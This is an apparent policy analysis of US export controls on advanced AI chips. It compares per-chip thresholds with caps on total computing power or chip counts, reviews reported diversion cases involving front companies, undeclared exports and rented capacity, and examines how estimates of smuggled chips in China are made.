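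Chips are also hard to count because one package can contain several dies. Suppose a manufacturer puts two dies, each with 18,000 TPP, into one package. A shipment of 100,000 packages then contains 200,000 dies. If the cap counts packages, the manufacturer can export more computing power under it by putting four dies in each, and if it counts dies, the manufacturer can make each die larger or faster. The shipment's total TPP is 3.6 billion whether the rule counts packages or dies, so a cap on total computing power doesn't depend on that choice.

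Even with an agreed unit, 100,000 chips can have anything from 0.24 to 5.4 billion TPP, depending on the model.

| 100,000 chips of this model | TPP of each chip | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 0.24 billion |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.58 billion |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 2.09 billion |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 3.6 billion |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 5.4 billion |

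The relative speed of two chip models can vary with the number format. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20. 100,000 H20s could therefore match the speed of about 15,000 to 30,000 H100s, even before considering memory.

A quota that lasts several years makes this worse. BIS also handles Nvidia's licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and a quota for such a country might cover chips that don't exist yet. Suppose it allowed 100,000 chips a year for three years without naming a model. A buyer that took H200s in the first year, B200s in the second and B300s in the third would receive 10.6 billion TPP in total. Under a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, the buyer would receive about 4.7 billion.

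Expressing a quota in chip equivalents keeps the computing power constant, but makes the quota a cap on total computing power in different units. The seller again has to calculate each chip's performance, and both governments have to agree on the conversion. The governments could avoid this by naming the chip model and negotiating a new number whenever the model changes.

### When counting chips works better

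A cap on the number of chips can in some ways be more precise than a cap on TPP if it applies to one named model, because naming the model fixes the memory as well as the arithmetic speed. For example, a licence for 75,000 H200s allows 1.19 billion TPP. If the licence allowed that total without naming a model, the buyer could take about 500,000 H20s instead. Their combined arithmetic speed would be the same, but if IFP was right about the H20's speed at inference, they could do as much inference as 600,000 H100s.

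A cap on the number of chips is also easier to check than a cap on total computing power, if every chip has its own serial number. The exporter lists the serial numbers, and an official can compare the list with customs records and with the chips themselves. If two sellers report the same serial number, one of them has made a mistake or lied. An official can't check a total of 1.19 billion TPP this way until someone has identified the chips that make it up.

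The licence would still have to cover replacements. If 5 percent of 75,000 chips fail in a year, the buyer needs 3,750 new ones. Counting those against the cap would penalise the buyer for faulty hardware, but leaving them out would let the buyer get extra chips by claiming that working ones had failed. To prevent this, the seller could send each replacement only after receiving the failed chip and matching its serial number.

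A cap on the number of chips can cover several models if it also has a per-chip performance threshold. If 100,000 chips are each under the January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP, their total must be below 2.1 billion TPP. Most buyers would probably choose models close to the threshold, so BIS could predict the total fairly well without adding up every chip's TPP.

Serial numbers do not determine whether related companies count as one buyer. Some of the approvals for ByteDance and Tencent, for example, were for subsidiaries with different names. The Diffusion Rule's annual allowance had the same difficulty.

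## How chips are diverted and which rule each route defeats

Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. Smugglers usually lie about who is buying the chip or where it is going, or pass it on after an honest sale, rather than dispute its TPP or the size of a quota. Every kind of limit depends on truthful reports of who gets the chips and where they go, but some depend on them more than others, so a route that defeats a per-chip threshold may not defeat a cap.

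### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs a chip and TSMC makes it. A server builder, such as the American company Super Micro, installs it in a server, often with seven others. The builder sells the server to a data-centre operator, directly or through distributors and resellers. The operator may then rent it to customers, some of whom may be acting on behalf of someone else.

Each company normally knows its own customer but not the customer's customer. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to take part in inspections. But local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often handle these checks, and they have an incentive to make the sale. Even a careful seller can lose track of a server if a reseller quietly passes it on or the operator moves it after an inspection.

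BIS may never learn of a sale that needs no licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which exporters labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork seemed valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

### Who is liable after a resale

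The controls still apply after a resale, but the reseller has to obey them. A reseller that sends a controlled server from Thailand to China needs a BIS licence, just as the original exporter would have needed one to sell it to China directly. The original exporter is also liable if it knew the server would go to China, and the regulations define knowledge broadly.

Putting another company's name on the invoice doesn't remove the licence requirement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads its 2023 control on exports "for an entity" from China to include sales in which the Chinese company is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", as Holland & Knight report. The control also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which some sellers may have misunderstood. Quartz (2026) raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had used operations in countries such as Malaysia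 to buy advanced chips. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters had needed a licence for sales to these subsidiaries since November 2023.

Penalties can include up to 20 years in prison, according to Hart (2026) in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments announced charges against 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today. Commerce also claimed an 18-fold increase in fines over the Biden administration, though that figure covers all export-control cases.

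People abroad are harder to punish. Chinese law doesn't forbid vendors in China to sell the chips, and other governments have to prosecute under their own laws. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud after a US investigation into how the Chinese company DeepSeek got its chips (WorldECR, 2025).

### Front companies

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors allege that people at Super Micro arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that acted as a front and passed them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

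The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, and not all of it necessarily reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the prosecutors give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they allege that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. They also claim that most of the servers the defendants had the company order went to China.

The court has not yet decided most of this. EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, signed an agreement in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A third defendant, the former general manager of Super Micro Taiwan, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

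A front company doesn't have to be very convincing. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. Epoch AI lists 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for this case, compared with about 80,000 chips for the Super Micro case.

A per-chip threshold did little to stop sales to front companies in Thailand, because the chips were above the threshold but the stated destination did not require a licence. A cap might have worked better. By Epoch AI's estimate, about half of the 80,000 chips were B200s. If the rest were H100s or H200s, the total was about 2.1 billion TPP:

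40,000 × 36,000 + 40,000 × 15,832 ≈ 2.07 billion

That is more than two and a half times Thailand's entire allocation under the Diffusion Rule. Even spread over two years, OBON's purchases would have been nearly 40 times the annual allowance for a small customer. A cap of a few thousand chips would have had the same effect. The organisers could have set up more front companies in response, but they would have needed dozens, each with a plausible business and a willing seller.

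### Power capacity as a warning sign

A seller could also have compared OBON's orders with its electricity supply. According to Engadget, US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to house the servers. At the 2,700 watts per chip estimated earlier, 40,000 B200s alone would need 108 megawatts, so the officials' figure is plausible and perhaps a little low. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new project of that size would have attracted attention.

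Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", not a red flag. The company argued that start-ups can order its servers first, then borrow against them to pay for data-centre space. It also said that American companies follow existing law rather than the rules critics would prefer.

The point about financing is reasonable when a company orders servers but weaker once they arrive, because a company that has paid for servers loses money every month they sit in a warehouse. A seller could accept the order and ask for proof of a site and a power connection before each delivery. This wouldn't stop a smuggler with a real data centre, but it would make a front company much more expensive to run.

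Nvidia is right that the law was unclear about how much a seller had to check. BIS did not publish its eleven warning signs of diversion until May 2025, and prosecutors say OBON's servers were already going to China by then. BIS issued its 10-megawatt guideline the same month.

Large orders from Southeast Asia could also be for a use that seemed legal at the time. Daniel Remler, former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never got a straight answer about how the region could use so many chips without serving Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that many data centres there were serving Chinese customers by renting them computing power. A seller therefore could not conclude from a large Malaysian order that the buyer meant to smuggle the chips.

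Power use can also help officials check on chips after delivery. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. A site that has imported 10,000 B200s should draw up to about 27 megawatts. If it draws only 5 megawatts, most of the chips are probably idle, not yet installed or somewhere else, and officials have a reason to visit.

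### Undeclared exports

The smugglers in the Operation Gatekeeper case used straw purchasers (buyers acting for someone else) to buy chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence. They then relabelled the chips with an invented brand and falsely declared them as generic computer parts on the export paperwork. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) puts the value of the H100s, H200s and related items at $160 million or more.

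Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. When the Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025, it had charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, but neither had been convicted.

Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China. Another case in Epoch AI's list implies a price of about $25,000 each, which would make them worth about $44 million. Much of the $160 million worth of chips may therefore never have arrived.

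None of the three limits would have stopped these exports, because nobody told the authorities that the boxes contained AI chips. A customs officer who opened a box would have had to recognise the chips before their TPP or number mattered.

Smugglers apparently manage to hide large servers, though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was right that this is hard. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China, moved using forklifts and shipping containers. GZERO Media values those 74 at roughly $40 million. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Taiwan's Coast Guard had seized the other 56 in May.

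With eight chips in each server, the 74 servers would have 592 chips and about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold in section 744.24. But they would use only about 1% of a national cap of, say, 50,000 chips.

Prosecutors call one of the nine defendants, a manager at Nvidia, the "core figure" in the network. He is charged with forgery and breach of trust, which are offences under Taiwanese law regardless of US export rules. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that he knew of the alleged diversion, which it attributes to employees of other companies. The case has not gone to trial.

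In autumn 2026, US authorities also arrested Greg Lui, whom they accuse of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips to China. He too has only been charged. The alleged smuggling would be nearly twice as large as Operation Gatekeeper by value.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia visited its sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

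The difference doesn't prove that Megaspeed sent any chips to China. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited, and the two figures may not refer to the same date. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. But GZERO Media mentions an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

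The US government took a long time to act against Megaspeed. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the government didn't add the company to a trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation that month but announced no criminal charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

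Nvidia is a witness in the investigation, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. In December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if some customers were diverting chips, because it covers only what Nvidia believed. There is no sign that this was the scheme involving OBON. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

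Nvidia could notice the gap at Megaspeed just by comparing two chip counts, and a regulator could do the same without capping the number of chips. The 50,000 missing chips would total about 0.8 billion TPP if they were all H100s, or 1.8 billion if they were all B200s.

### Rented capacity

Much of Megaspeed's recorded business was supplying computing power to Chinese companies, which can be done without moving any chips to China. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. In one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of China's Alibaba, ordered 440 systems with Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) for $1.52 billion. Another records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also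 reports an $804 million order for GB300 equipment from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

The documents don't show that any hardware reached China or identify who ultimately used the computing power. The US government blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes the decision and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The 440 systems were probably whole racks, since they were worth about $3.5 million each, compared with about $540,000 for each server in the Taiwanese case. If each rack held 72 B200s, Apex's order totaled 1.14 billion TPP, or 95 times the threshold that now applies to rented computing power. A per-chip threshold based on where the chips go would not cover any of the order, because every chip could stay in Southeast Asia.

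### Split orders

A large order can attract attention even without a legal cap. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a broker who arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company, an order so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips in this deal. A more cautious broker could have split it into a dozen orders of 200 through different companies. One vendor in China told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, though that may have been all they needed.

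Where a sale needs a licence, splitting an order does not get around a per-chip threshold, because even one chip above the threshold needs a licence. Splitting can get around a cap. Under the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance, two small customers could have split an order for these 2,400 chips and bought them in a year without a licence, although the full order was too large for one.

The table assumes that officials apply each rule to the information they normally receive. Both caps apply to each buyer separately, except where the table mentions rented computing power.

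| Route | Per-chip threshold | Aggregate cap | Headcount cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end user | Only if the stated destination needs a licence, and BIS can still be deceived | Yes, if one front company buys too much | Yes, if one front company buys too many chips |
| Undeclared export | No | No | No |
| Resale after delivery | No, unless the reseller applies for a licence | Only if someone checks what the first buyer still has | Only if someone checks, but a simple count is enough |
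| Split orders | Yes, where the destination needs a licence | Only if officials connect the buyers | Only if officials connect the buyers |
| Rented capacity | No | Yes, if it covers remote access | Yes, if it covers remote access, but it ignores the power of each chip |

A licence requirement for every advanced chip and a limit on each buyer's total complement each other. A buyer can get around the limit by splitting an order, but each part still needs a licence. A buyer that deceives BIS about its purpose can still attract attention by ordering more chips than its business could use. Smugglers who never declare the chips avoid both rules.

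### Whether a short list helps enforcement

One argument for controlling only the most powerful chips is that officials can concentrate on the shipments that matter. The Taiwanese case gives this some support. Matching its 32 million TPP with H20s would take about 13,500 chips, or nearly 1,700 eight-chip servers instead of 74. If officials have time to track only a few thousand servers, they will cover far more computing power by tracking the strongest ones.

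But smugglers benefit in the same way. They can move a useful amount of computing power in 74 servers, while moving 1,700 would require many more containers, warehouses and helpers. Each server that officials miss also provides about 23 times as much computing power.

A rule that covers only a few chip models may still cover many shipments, because data centres everywhere want the most powerful chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so an official who checked buyers at random would mostly find honest ones.

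The Megaspeed investigation also suggests that the length of the list of controlled chips wasn't the main problem. Officials had identified the company in 2024 and knew which chips to look for, but it stayed off the blacklist for about two years. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings.

### The price of a smuggled chip

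The opposite argument is that a short list makes smuggling more profitable, because the controlled chips become rare and valuable in China. Epoch AI suggests resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case on its list, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million, a premium of only 28 percent.

If the $40 million in the Taiwanese case was the manufacturer's price, a premium of 50 to 100 percent would be worth $20 million to $40 million. The smugglers would have to pay brokers and shippers out of this, but that would still be a large reward for moving 74 machines.

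Chinese buyers would hardly pay the premiums they do for smuggled Nvidia chips if they could easily get equally good ones from Huawei, although Nvidia says Huawei's progress has removed the need for smuggling. Bloomberg also reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors.

But these premiums don't show that a short list is to blame. In April 2025 the United States effectively lengthened the list by requiring a licence for the H20. China had legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s until then. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. Epoch AI thinks the H20 restriction increased the incentive to smuggle, and notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted it.

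This suggests that a longer list can make smuggling more profitable by taking away the legal alternatives. The evidence isn't conclusive. The B200 was new at the time and was the most sought-after chip on the black market, so some of that trade would probably have happened anyway.

The premium on smuggled chips seems to depend more on how much they outperform the best legal chip than on how many models are on the list. Allowing sales of the H200 narrows that gap and should make smuggling less attractive, but it also gives China more computing power. BIS approved sales to China equivalent to about a million H100s in the six months to May 2026, while Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, legal sales on that scale could be worse than the smuggling they prevent.

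### The licence for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. In the rule, BIS describes the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to orders of any size, so it extends the per-chip threshold to more destinations. Under this rule, the seller would have had to apply to BIS before sending any servers to OBON, and BIS could have asked where the 100 megawatts would come from.

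BIS reviews each application on its merits, according to National Law Review. It considers US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. Most licence exceptions are unavailable. Exporters had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way, according to A&O Shearman.

The licence isn't necessary if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report that names the companies involved and their ultimate parents, and lists the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. From these reports and the licence applications, BIS should be able to add up the computing power and the number of chips that exporters declare for each of the five countries. It has the information for a national cap on either, although the rule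 doesn't set one.

The exemption for American companies may also help smugglers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese ownership had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The 2023 control still requires a licence for exports to such a company if it has a Chinese parent, but one owned by individuals and headquartered in California appears to qualify for the exemption. It would need a licence to resell the chips to a Malaysian company, but BIS could enforce that requirement only if it found out about the sale.

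The new requirement has already affected trade. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Honest buyers there now face delays too, and BIS, already short of licensing staff, has more applications to review.

Smugglers may also move to countries where exporters still need no licence. Taiwan, where prosecutors say one group obtained 130 servers, isn't among the five listed countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on those that tolerate evasion. Some governments have started to introduce their own chip controls. The Malaysian trade ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells companies how to comply with Malaysia's controls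 on the export, transit and transhipment of advanced AI chips. These controls give Malaysian officials a legal basis for stopping a server bound for China, even if the original exporter didn't need an American licence.

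## Why estimates of chip numbers disagree

To enforce a cap, officials need to know how many chips a buyer already has. Chipmakers rarely publish sales for each model, and smugglers don't report their sales, so most public figures for the number of AI chips in China are estimates. Many of these estimates depend on the same data. IFP and ChinaTalk, for example, both rely on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so an error in those can carry over into their own figures.

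### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, but not the number of chips it sells. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows the average price exactly. For an H100 or H200 in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of revenue could mean anywhere from 312,500 to 400,000 chips. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38 percent above the price of the chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips.

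The split between models is uncertain too. Nvidia has never published separate sales for the H100 and H200, and Epoch AI counts them together, so IFP had to assume that half of the combined sales were H200s when it calculated how many China could buy under the January 2026 rule. If the true share were 60 percent, IFP's estimate of the limit would rise from 787,500 to 945,000.

Nvidia has released enough information for a rough check. Jensen Huang disclosed how many chips the company had sold outside China by October 2025 from two generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwell.

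| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Huang's own figure for Blackwell was 6 million, because he counted the two dies in each package separately. Someone who thought he meant packages would have concluded that Epoch AI had missed more than half of them. Even when both figures are in packages, the model's estimate for Blackwell is about 15 percent too low. Epoch AI suggests that the prices it assumes may be slightly too high, or that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

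These are good results for an outside estimate, but Nvidia is an unusually easy company to study. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' volume estimates. Analysts can also work from components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* sets out how much high-bandwidth memory, packaging capacity and logic silicon each kind of chip requires. A company can't ship more finished chips than its memory supply allows, however many dies it has. But manufacturers use the components some time before they sell the chips, so comparing component use with sales in the same quarter can be misleading.

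### Chips that Epoch AI counted twice

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI estimates the holdings of the largest owners, subtracts them from total sales, and puts the rest in a category called "Other". In April 2026 it found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so it had counted them in both Oracle's total and "Other". The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent of the estimated total, and brought the ownership data back into line with Epoch AI's separate estimate of sales.

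An error of 5 percent in the world total, or a million H100s, amounts to 15.8 billion TPP, which is 20 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. It is also more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power that smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. If officials tried to find China's undeclared chips by subtracting every known chip from world sales, a small percentage error in the total could be larger than the number of undeclared chips.

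Ownership data also leave out rented computing power. Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. The data can therefore show that Oracle owns a chip, but not that a Chinese company is using it.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Nvidia's sales figures include smuggled chips, usually recorded as sales to countries other than China. To estimate how many reached China, researchers have to start from known smuggling cases.

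Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines estimates from two models. The diversion model starts from chips that left the legal supply chain, and the resale model starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Since a smuggled chip is normally both diverted and resold, the two models should give roughly the same total.

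For the diversion model, Epoch AI listed cases in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations. The cases involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of that computing power, so the list depends heavily on two sets of allegations that no court has fully tested.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of all smuggling these cases represent. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of it, the total is

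282,000 / 0.25 = 1,128,000

At a detection rate of 10 percent, the same cases would imply 2.8 million. The estimate's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, with a median of 25 percent, but a note gives a range of 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The table shows the result of dividing by each of these rates.

| Share of smuggling detected | If all 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China | If about 153,000 did |
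|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The diversion model's own median is 530,000, less than half of 1,128,000, because Epoch AI does not assume that every chip on its list reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed. Using the middle of both ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80 percent, which lowers the total to about 153,000. The last column of the table uses that figure and comes close to the model's 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The match isn't exact because the model uses many random combinations of values, not just the middle ones.

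The two published ranges have almost the same median, so their disagreement matters little for the central estimate. It matters more at the low end, where going from 60 to 80 percent removes another quarter of the total.

The larger weakness is that nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. That is reasonable, but chip smugglers differ from tax evaders in many ways, and a rate of 15 or 40 percent would be about as easy to defend.

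A newly discovered case is also hard to interpret. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information, which alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips to China. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, this one network moved more chips than are on Epoch AI's whole list, though the two probably overlap. If the detection rate stayed at 25 percent, detecting 240,000 additional H100s would add 960,000 to the estimate. But finding such a large case would also suggest that investigators had been missing less than before, so the rate should go up.

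### What dealers in China sell

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists have found the dealers fairly easily because they advertise. Epoch AI cites one newspaper that reported more than 70 dealers in 2024 and another that reported nearly 100.

Dealers' sales are much harder to establish. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The total would be 120,000 chips with 75 dealers selling 1,600 each, under 8,000 with the lowest values, and 1.8 million with the highest. The dealers are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and the model allows for differences between them. Still, a few very large dealers could account for most of the trade, and a reporter who talks to a dozen small ones would not find this out.

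Epoch AI also adds chips to its estimate for companies that arrange their own smuggling without using these dealers, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips. The estimate could also be too high, because dealers may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers or sell the same chips to one another.

The resale model has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random results from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because both models occasionally produce very high results. Suppose each model could produce only 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million, all equally likely. Each model's median would be 500,000, but the median of their average would be 650,000.

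Averaging also narrows the interval, because when one model gives a very high result, the other usually gives a more ordinary one. This narrowing is fully justified only if the models' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Both models use some of the same cases, so if a journalist exaggerated one of those cases, both estimates would shift in the same direction. The true uncertainty may therefore be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

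### Three estimates, in chips and in computing power

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which buy large quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers and send some of the chips on to China.

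CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is not far from the model's figure, but CNAS itself calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before news of the Super Micro case, so that one indictment raised the estimate by 30 percent.

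Epoch AI compares these results with its own, year by year.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 24 percent higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30 percent higher for 2025. In H100-equivalents, the gap widens to about 54 percent in both years, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. For 2024, it assumes that 83 percent were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 percent in CNAS's model, and that the rest were older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or B300s. Checking a cap on total computing power requires knowing which models smugglers took as well as how many, so it leaves more room for disagreement than checking a cap on the number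 of chips.

Converting a number of chips into computing power can go wrong even when everyone accepts the number. ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, reasoning that smugglers would take the best chips available. In Epoch AI's comparison, CNAS's estimate comes to only 103,000 H100-equivalents, because an A100 has less than a third of an H100's computing power.

All three estimates fall well within each other's ranges. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for its resale model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the later estimates probably include some of that error.

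### Servers from Malaysia

Customs records offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't require guessing how much of it is detected. When the exports one country records don't match the imports its trading partner records, someone may have hidden the goods on the way. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

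Smuggling could easily produce this $3.2 billion gap. A smuggler has to hide restricted chips from Malaysian customs but has less reason to hide them in China. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October Malaysian officials intercepted 30 servers in an airport free-trade zone, on their way to another Asian country with paperwork that described them as electrical components. If they had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, China would have recorded importing servers that Malaysia had not recorded as servers.

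There are also innocent explanations. Countries commonly record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are shipped next. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a distributor in Singapore bought ordinary servers from one of these factories and sold them to China, Malaysia might record an export to Singapore, while China might record an import from Malaysia. Malaysia's export figures may also leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. Freight and insurance, which import values often include and export values don't, would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

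The records also don't show which servers contained AI chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that the international product codes it uses cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, and the evidence supports little more than that.

Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap was for restricted AI servers, the computing power it bought would be uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip, so the gap would represent about 91,000 H100s. Racks of B200s cost perhaps $45,000 per chip, so it would represent about 71,000 B200s, with the computing power of nearly 180,000 H100s. If importers declared black-market prices at twice the normal level, both estimates would be half as large.

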